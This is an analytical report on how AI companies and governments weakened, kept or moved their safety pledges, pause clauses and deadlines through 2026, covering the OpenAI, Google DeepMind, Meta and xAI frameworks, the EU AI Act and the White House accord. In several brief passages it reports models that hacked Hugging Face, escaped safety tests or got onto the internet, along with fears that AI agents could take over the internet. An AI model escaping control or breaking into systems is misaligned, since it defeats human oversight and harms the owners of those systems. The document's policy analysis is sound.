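In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the four ratings with two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, which is close to the old rule but vaguer. OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards strict enough for that level. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can still reverse the decision.

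In 2025 OpenAI lowered its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and raised the one for biology. A model could reach the 2023 cybersecurity threshold by finding and exploiting flaws "across all software projects". Doing so in many well-protected critical systems is now enough, so OpenAI must act sooner. The 2023 biology threshold included a model that could help anyone make a known weapon. OpenAI dropped that condition, so such a model now stays at High unless it meets another Critical condition.

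OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, although its recent models had already reached medium risk in that category (Axios, *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025). OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It kept separate rules against using its products for political campaigning. OpenAI could already release models rated medium, so the change did not unblock any existing model, but it removed the limit that a more persuasive model would have hit.

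A year later, OpenAI covered a similar risk, "harmful manipulation", in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The 2025 wording caused a dispute in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with High cybersecurity capability. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale internal use of such a model. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard, but argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models able to act alone for long periods, an ability OpenAI had no robust way to test.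 Mowshowitz and the AI researcher Steven Adler disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. Their reading is better, because the framework mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the danger but does not make it a condition for requiring the safeguards.

OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress. The 2025 version described safeguards in detail only for High models, so OpenAI was working out stricter requirements while already developing a model that might be Critical.

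OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", with monitoring and evidence of alignment throughout training. Those additions would make the framework stricter, but rewriting the framework also gives OpenAI a chance to change its halt rule just as the rule starts to matter.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 set seven thresholds, covering autonomy, biology, cybersecurity and AI research. If a model came close to one before the safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add other protocols, such as more precise tests. So even the first version did not always require a pause. Under the weaker February 2025 version, recorded in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), the company's response "may involve" a hold.

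The rules for handling risk in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, do not mention a hold. The company can develop or release a model over a threshold if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. For models that people could misuse, only external release requires the company to show first that its safeguards are good enough. Further development depends on how well it protects the weights, and it can accept less protection than it recommends if other developers protect similar models no better.

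One of the AI research thresholds also changed so that a model meets it only after progress has sped up. In 2024 it covered a model that could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. The 2026 version covers a model that developers have already used to accelerate progress substantially, and it gives no number.

Other changes strengthened the framework. Google DeepMind now has a threshold for harmful manipulation and lower warning levels for weapons help and for models that might evade basic oversight. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the latest version an improvement overall but finds its governance section thin. The framework leaves the approval of releases to an "appropriate governance function" that it does not identify.

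Companies also largely decide for themselves when to retest a model. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told The Midas Project that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied because Deep Think ran on that model, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on a new model. Under the April framework, Google must fully reassess a model after a big jump in performance only if it believes the jump could undermine the case that the risks are acceptable.

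### Meta and xAI

Meta published its first framework in early 2025, and METR counted it among those with conditions for halting development. In April 2026, Meta replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. The new framework labels what happens at the Critical threshold "Develop with Mitigations". It allows Meta to continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", although a stricter later passage requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

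Meta must protect a Critical model's weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". If adequate security were possible but very expensive, Meta could use the commercial condition to justify weaker protection. Meta's Chief AI Officer oversees the process and can approve releases.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework "more rigorous", and Meta did add detailed reporting. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) disclosed in July that the model reached the High threshold before safeguards. Meta released the model after concluding that the safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. The release followed the rule for High models, but Meta itself judged both the model's risk before safeguards and the risk that remained after them.

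xAI replaced numbers with judgement. After releasing a coding model that broke its August 2025 limit on the MASK test of lying, it released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which came in just under the limit at 49 percent. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that the test had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. In the June 2026 framework, the rules for accepting risk contain no numerical limit, and xAI will proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. The old number may have been a poor measure of danger, but outsiders could at least see when a model exceeded it.

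| Company | First framework | Latest framework | Who decides | If a rival has weaker safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | No further development if risk is still critical after safeguards | Halt at Critical until safeguards are specified (rewrite announced in August 2026) | Chief executive, whom the board can reverse | May lower its own, on published conditions |
| Google DeepMind | A hold or extra protocols if safeguards are not ready | Proceed if risk is acceptable | An unnamed "governance function" | May take this into account when judging risk and security |
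| Meta | Conditions for halting development | "Develop with Mitigations" | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | No explicit exception in its thresholds |
| xAI | Draft with example limits | Proceed if risk is acceptable | Not named in the rule on accepting risk | Not mentioned in the rule on accepting risk |

### How the competitor clause works

OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025. Before relying on it, the company must go through these steps:

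1. It rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards.
2. It judges that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
3. It announces publicly that it is lowering them.
4. It keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and shares evidence of this.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one, and that the framework's changes divided safety experts. The clause would still require some safeguards. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it argued that the model's safeguards were sufficient on their own.

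The basic argument for such a clause is that a careful company achieves little by refusing help that anyone can get elsewhere. If terrorists can already get the same help from an unprotected model, strict refusals by OpenAI mostly inconvenience legitimate biologists. The argument against one company pausing on its own is instead based on METR's original worry that less careful developers would take the lead.

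The main argument against OpenAI's clause is that each company's exception can trigger the next, even if each decision looks reasonable when the company makes it. Suppose one company releases a model whose safeguards stop half of all attempts to get dangerous help, while OpenAI and a third company each stop 95 percent. OpenAI decides that attackers will use the weaker model anyway and relaxes its own safeguards to stop only 60 percent. The third company now sees two less protected models on the market and does the same. If the first company then fixes its model, the other two companies' models are the least protected, and the clause does not require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards.

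OpenAI's conditions would slow this process, because OpenAI has to keep its safeguards above the rival's level and its announcement gives outsiders a chance to object. Google DeepMind's version has neither condition. When the company assesses the risk of misuse, it can consider whether another public model has similar abilities and less effective safeguards, and it does not have to announce that this affected its decision.

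The argument from availability is also much stronger for some dangers than for others. A second source of the same weapons advice may add little risk, but a second AI system that escapes human control is a separate danger. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. It does not list rivals' safeguards as a factor in judging whether a model that could accelerate AI research is safe to deploy, but it does let the company consider rivals' security when deciding how well to protect that model's weights.

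### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause. Its AI Safety Index graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven reviewers read the evidence, chose how to weight the indicators and assigned grades, which the institute averaged.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
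| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

The institute is not a neutral judge, since it organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Axios noted that several reviewers also have significant concerns about advanced AI. The three companies that failed were among the four that did not answer the institute's survey, so missing information may have lowered their grades. Individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

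But the companies' own public documents largely support the finding about pause pledges. Anthropic removed its general commitment to pause. Google DeepMind changed "would" to "may" and then dropped any mention of a hold, although its original pledge already allowed an alternative. Meta's case is less clear-cut because it kept a condition for stopping development but softened the language and limited its security duty to what is commercially practicable.

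The finding fits OpenAI least well. OpenAI's April 2025 framework kept the duty to halt at Critical and stated it more plainly than before, so "voided" would be wrong. "Weakened" is fair because the competitor clause also applies to Critical models. The index also predates OpenAI's training pauses.

### Military use

AI companies also loosened their restrictions on military work. OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses in January 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November, and in February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The Future of Life Institute found that these three companies and Anthropic had gradually reversed earlier bans and by 2026 were seeking defence partnerships, as xAI and Mistral already were.

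Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use, Anthropic kept both limits and lost the contract.

The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that could endanger national security. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still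 stood in mid-November.

Anthropic's refusal is one of the clearest cases of an AI company keeping a red line despite serious consequences. A company that cared little about its limits would probably have given them up to keep the contract, so the refusal is much stronger evidence of commitment than an untested pledge. In one respect, the limits were easier to keep than a pause clause, because the Pentagon was openly asking Anthropic to give them up and the company did not have to decide whether an ambiguous test result had crossed a threshold.

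It is much harder to know whether a customer respects such a limit once it has the model. The index cites a reported link between Claude and an American strike in Iran that killed around 120 children. Amodei admitted he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. A human decision would be consistent with a ban on autonomous weapons, but the company cannot confirm that its limits held without knowing how its model was used.

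## Dates set by governments and international bodies

Governments have also missed dates they set themselves. At Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union planned to produce proposals for shared risk thresholds by the next summit, in France. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Declaration on Commitments to Address Severe AI Risks* records that the thresholds were meant to cover, among other risks, AI systems able to evade human oversight, and that companies, academics and civil society would help draft the proposals. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

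The countries listed in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) include France and India, which hosted the next two summits. Both governments had therefore agreed to the work in the statement before they wrote the agendas for their own summits.

### From Seoul to Delhi

Some work continued after Seoul. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asked the public for views on risk thresholds in the summer of 2024. An international scientific report on AI risks, which governments commissioned at the first summit in 2023, came out in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit.

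The Paris summit of February 2025 ended without shared thresholds or a new date for them. About 60 countries, including France, India and China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that dealt mainly with access, jobs, competition and energy use. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The British government thought the statement was too vague about global governance and did not do enough on national security.

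Governments had a reasonable excuse for not finishing the thresholds, because companies struggled to apply thresholds even to their own models, and 27 countries would have found it harder to agree on shared ones. But the governments had committed only to bringing proposals for discussion, so a rough draft with the disagreements marked would have been enough.

By the Delhi summit in February 2026, the emphasis had shifted further away from safety. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, contrasted the New Delhi Declaration's stress on security, technical solutions and "industry-led voluntary measures" with the heavy focus on safety in the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. It noted that the Delhi text was close to the Trump administration's position.

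The names of the meetings also moved away from "safety". The first was called the AI Safety Summit, the Paris meeting was the AI Action Summit, and the Delhi meeting was the AI Impact Summit. Days after Paris, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. "Security" usually refers to attackers and misuse, while "safety" also covers systems that cause harm nobody intended. The new names do not prove that the work changed, and the British institute went on testing models. But the thresholds were part of the safety agenda, and later hosts had other priorities.

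### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

Campaigners tried to set their own date with the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which was launched on 22 September 2025 and attracted more than 200 prominent signatories. CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* lists among them the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ian Goodfellow, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the actor Stephen Fry, along with Nobel Prize winners and former heads of state.

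The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to agree on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. It proposes building on existing international frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments so that all developers of advanced AI are held to the same thresholds, which companies could not change on their own.

With less than a month left, governments have not reached such an agreement and have no realistic prospect of negotiating one in time. The date was always ambitious, because it gave governments only fifteen months and they had already failed to produce draft thresholds in the nine months between Seoul and Paris.

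The closest thing to a response came exactly one year after the launch. On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a joint statement by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Norway, Australia, Spain and Singapore, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. They cited recent cases of AI systems escaping safety tests and breaking into real systems, and made three requests:

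- Companies should test models before release, as a mandatory step, and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation.
- Members of the United Nations should consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance, and call states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

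The last request shows how little had happened since Seoul. In 2024 governments planned to have proposals for shared thresholds within months, but by 2026 no thresholds had been agreed, and a smaller group was asking others to consider a body that would act on them.

The group also lacked the countries it most needed, with Stanciuc listing the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent. All of them except China had signed the Seoul ministerial statement. Refusing to sign does not necessarily mean opposition, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. But most companies that build the most capable models are American or Chinese, so an agreement without either country would leave those companies mostly answerable to governments that had not joined.

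Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that on 24 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to do most of the persuading. His request also has the same weakness as the Global Call, because the governments that would have to act have not accepted the date.

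### The European Union's delays

The EU has set dates in law, which makes them much harder to ignore. Its AI Act of 2024 phases in different duties over several years. The EU met some of its dates and missed or moved others:

| Step | Original date | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bans on some uses, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Took effect on time |
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | 30 April 2025 | Late, with work continuing into 2026 |
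| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | Published 10 July 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Took effect on time |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The code of practice matters most for severe risks. It explains how developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can comply with the Act, and includes a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. Article 56 of the Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025. Around a thousand participants commented on the drafts, and the Commission attributed the delay to requests for more time. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, had complained that large technology companies had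 better access to the drafting than other participants.

The code came out 69 days late, which left companies 23 days before the duties it explained took effect. The Commission could have cited the delay as a reason to postpone those duties, as some companies wanted, but it did not. For the most capable models, the EU therefore missed a preparatory deadline but kept the more important date, when the duties took effect.

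The AI Act classifies systems as "high-risk" mostly by how people use them, for example to sort job applications or decide who gets a loan. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties are broad, so European standards bodies were supposed to turn them into detailed technical requirements. A provider that follows the official standards gets a legal presumption that it has complied.

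European standards bodies missed their original deadline of 30 April 2025 for the technical standards that support the EU AI Act. That July, dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act, and a European Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause and no grace period. But on 19 November the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

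The European Commission first proposed tying the start of the duties for high-risk AI systems to the technical standards. Providers would have had six months to comply after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other support were available, or twelve months for AI in regulated products. The latest possible start dates were December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. The European Parliament and the member states wanted certainty and fixed those dates, so the duties will not start sooner even if the standards are finished early.

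Supporters of postponement argued that companies could not sensibly prepare without knowing what the standards would require. A small firm might pay for one set of tests and then find that it needed different ones to meet the standard. Many national authorities were not ready to supervise compliance either.

Opponents of the delay, including many digital rights groups and trade unions, objected that people refused a job or a loan by a faulty system would have to wait longer for protection. The text of the Act also supported their case. Its duties do not legally depend on the standards, which are voluntary, and Article 41 provides an alternative to delay by letting the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies are late. Writing them would have taken time too, but the Commission could have started when the standards bodies missed their date.

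The postponement also affects how likely companies think another delay is. In a hypothetical example, a company would pay an extra €1 million to prepare before the standards exist, and would lose €3 million if the law took effect while it was unprepared. If it puts the chance of a delay at 20 percent, waiting costs it 0.8 × €3 million, or €2.4 million on average, so it prepares. If it raises that estimate to 70 percent after the first postponement, waiting costs 0.3 × €3 million, or €0.9 million on average, so it waits.

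When many companies wait, lawmakers face an unprepared industry and have a stronger reason to postpone again. This is the same problem as in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. The EU can avoid it if the standards are ready well before December 2027, because that would remove the main excuse for the first delay.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short voluntary agreement at the White House. Press reports call it either the White House Accord on Super Intelligence or the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also been among the first to sign the 2023 White House commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in 2023, did not sign the 2026 agreement.

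Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
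3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

Suppose a model under test finds a way onto the internet, as happened at OpenAI that summer. The first layer should raise an alarm. The second should identify beforehand any training runs the alarm does not cover, which was one of the gaps OpenAI later closed. The outside auditor should catch what the internal team missed or played down, and the board committee should stop executives from leaving the gap open because a release is close.

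This design is sensible, and it is better than most company frameworks in giving outsiders and board members a regular role. But its layers only check whether controls work. They don't define how much danger is too much, and they include no capability threshold or pause clause. If an auditor reported that the monitoring worked perfectly and had detected a dangerous model, the company would still decide for itself whether to release it.

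Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. He also doubted that outsiders could check much, because the models are "very complex".

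The signatories and their critics disagreed about whether the accord was enough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called it a start. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, already treated it as a success, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*) welcomed it as a path to self-regulation but thought it left important questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

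The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord could therefore also serve as a trial run for regulation, as METR had hoped the first company policies would. But in 2026 the president opposed new federal legislation and said that companies should police themselves.

The companies made their promises under the accord to a president who can use government power against them, a source of pressure that an ordinary company pledge lacks. But the government had recently used that power against Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on military use. Companies therefore have reason to fear displeasing the administration, but not necessarily to fear breaking a safety promise.

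### The deadlines of 3 December

The September text set no dates, so no company could miss a deadline in the first 65 days. The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, took on the follow-up. It began work in October with a 120-day time limit and told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

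On 3 December the task force met the companies and agreed on dates. Ashley Gold of Semafor first reported the agreement that day, citing an administration official. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Gold's report, which described official deadlines for "four central goals" of a nonbinding accord. The White House published the commitments that evening. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, replaced it on the list of companies.

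By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company also "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by that date to review its compliance, a softer wording quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

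The auditor is the most useful of these, and companies have 28 days to hire one. That is very short for a company starting from nothing, but Anthropic had already let METR review an unredacted risk report and may need little more than a new contract. Hiring an auditor is also easier than completing the audit, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. A company could sign a contract within the 28 days and then spend months negotiating what the auditor may see.

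The minimum standards have a similar problem because each company sets its own. If one company requires monitoring every training run and another requires monitoring only finished models, both could meet the January date.

### What a new date can still achieve

The administration asking for these dates has missed some of its own. *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, April 2026) lists a Commerce Department review of state AI laws among them. That delay also kept the Federal Communications Commission from starting on time, because it was supposed to consider a national reporting standard for AI 90 days after Commerce identified the state laws that conflicted with federal policy.

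A new date deserves more confidence than the last one only if something else has changed. Someone with the power to act may have accepted it, the task may have become easier, or missing the date may now carry a penalty. The dates still ahead differ a great deal on this:

| Date | What is due | Have those who must act accepted it? | What happens if they miss it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | International agreement on red lines | No | No penalty |
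| 31 December 2026 | Auditors, internal teams and roadmaps at six companies | Yes | Embarrassment, perhaps government displeasure |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards at the same companies, and board reviews if possible | Yes, though they only "aim" to hold the reviews | The same |
| November 2027 | Global framework on AI risks | No | No penalty |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties in the EU | Binding whether or not companies agree | Fines, unless lawmakers move the date again |

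A deadline that nobody with power has accepted can still help campaigners, because it gives journalists a reason to ask governments what they have done. The effect probably weakens with repetition, since governments that ignored the end-of-2026 deadline without consequences have learned that they can probably ignore the November 2027 one too.

Lawmakers can postpone a date set in law, but they have to do it publicly. To delay the high-risk duties, the Commission had to publish a proposal, give its reasons and get the agreement of both the Parliament and the member states. Opponents therefore had months to contest a specific proposal. The Seoul thresholds, which were not law, lapsed without anyone having to propose dropping them.

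New pledges can also distract from old ones, because a company with several overlapping sets of principles can usually point to one it is keeping. The day after the White House set its deadlines, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting hosted by King Charles III.

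The White House dates have the advantage of being close and specific. Most of the people who agreed to them will still be in their jobs when the dates arrive, and a company can hardly blame changed circumstances for missing a deadline so soon. From 1 January 2027, anyone can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, when it hired the auditor, and what it has allowed the auditor to see.

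## Calls for a pause and what followed

The Global Call for AI Red Lines gave governments a deadline they had not agreed to. Two and a half years earlier, other campaigners had tried something similar with AI companies. The demands in later calls varied, and by 2026 some of these calls came from the people running the companies.

### The six-month letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came out on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It demanded a six-month pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if that failed. During the pause, companies and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit.

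More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* lists Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI made image generators, among the signatories. The organisers quoted OpenAI, which had written that "at some point" it might be important to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. The organisers said that point had arrived.

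The GPT-4 benchmark was hard to apply. The letter did not define "more powerful", and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4. A rival planning a large training run could not be sure beforehand whether its model would count as more powerful.

No major company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so for part of the period OpenAI may have done what the letter asked without agreeing to it. Google, by contrast, announced in May that it was training Gemini. When it released the model in December, it claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests.

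Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter came out, and he announced it in July. By xAI's own figures, its first model was weaker than GPT-4, so he did not strictly break the terms he had signed. But he was one of the few signatories who could build stronger models, and he spent the six months of the proposed pause starting another competitor. That looks bad, though someone who sincerely wanted a pause but expected nobody else to stop might have done the same.

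Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the Guardian that September that the letter had more impact than he had expected. He thought the letter had made it socially acceptable to worry aloud about AI, and pointed to hearings in the US Senate and the upcoming British summit. This is plausible, but GPT-4 was also alarming politicians at the time, and nobody can separate the two effects. The White House pledges and Anthropic's first safety policy also appeared within the six months, but neither was the set of shared, audited protocols the letter had asked for.

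Dario Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, and compares the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good objection to pausing for alignment research but a poor one to the rest of the letter, because nobody needed a deceptive model to set up a regulator or audits. Amodei was asking Congress for mandatory audits three years later.

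### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a new statement that dropped the six-month limit and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the statement called for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

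The coalition was unusually broad. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and more than 134,000 people had signed by 2026. The statement does not say who would judge whether scientists agreed, how much public support would be enough, or when ordinary work on better models becomes work on superintelligence. A company can therefore keep training its next model whether or not it endorses the principle.

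By early September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Congress has not passed a law of that kind. Such a law would avoid the main weakness of the open letters, their reliance on companies volunteering, but it would still need to define the banned systems and would not bind developers in China.

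### The employees' letter

By then, people inside the companies were also making demands. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version listed 1,171 signatories, and Willison (2026) found 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

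The letter warns that once AI automates AI research, capabilities may improve faster than people can understand or control. It asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace this work, not that any company slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one, with a third party to support it (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

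The signatories explained this caution by saying that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. In an invented example, two companies each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, even though both would get 3 by slowing down. An agreement helps only if each can see whether the other is keeping it. Companies and countries did not yet have a way to check this, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* points out.

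The argument is sound, but it also made the letter easy to sign. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. OpenAI wrote in its endorsement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The campaigners of 2023 had objected to almost the same phrase.

Some signatories wanted more, including John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, who hoped that companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. He also valued the letter for establishing "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. This is probably its main achievement, because a company that privately favours slowing down may not dare to suggest it if it believes its rivals are all opposed. After July, companies could no longer believe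 that.

### 12 September 2026

Less than seven weeks later, the heads of the leading companies went further than their employees had. Berkowitz gives the times, all in US Eastern Time, for that Saturday:

- At 10 a.m. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of about 3,800 words.
- An hour later Musk quoted it on X and wrote "Dario is right". He had stayed out of the July letter.
- At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.
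- At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the essay pointed towards "the right path forward", although the details needed work.

Late that night, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know the proposals were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Others distrusted the proposals for different reasons, but Sacks at least suggested a way to test whether the companies meant them.

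Amodei attributed his change of mind to two developments, not to any of the earlier letters. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of AI agents that was more capable and no better behaved could take over the entire internet.

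He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

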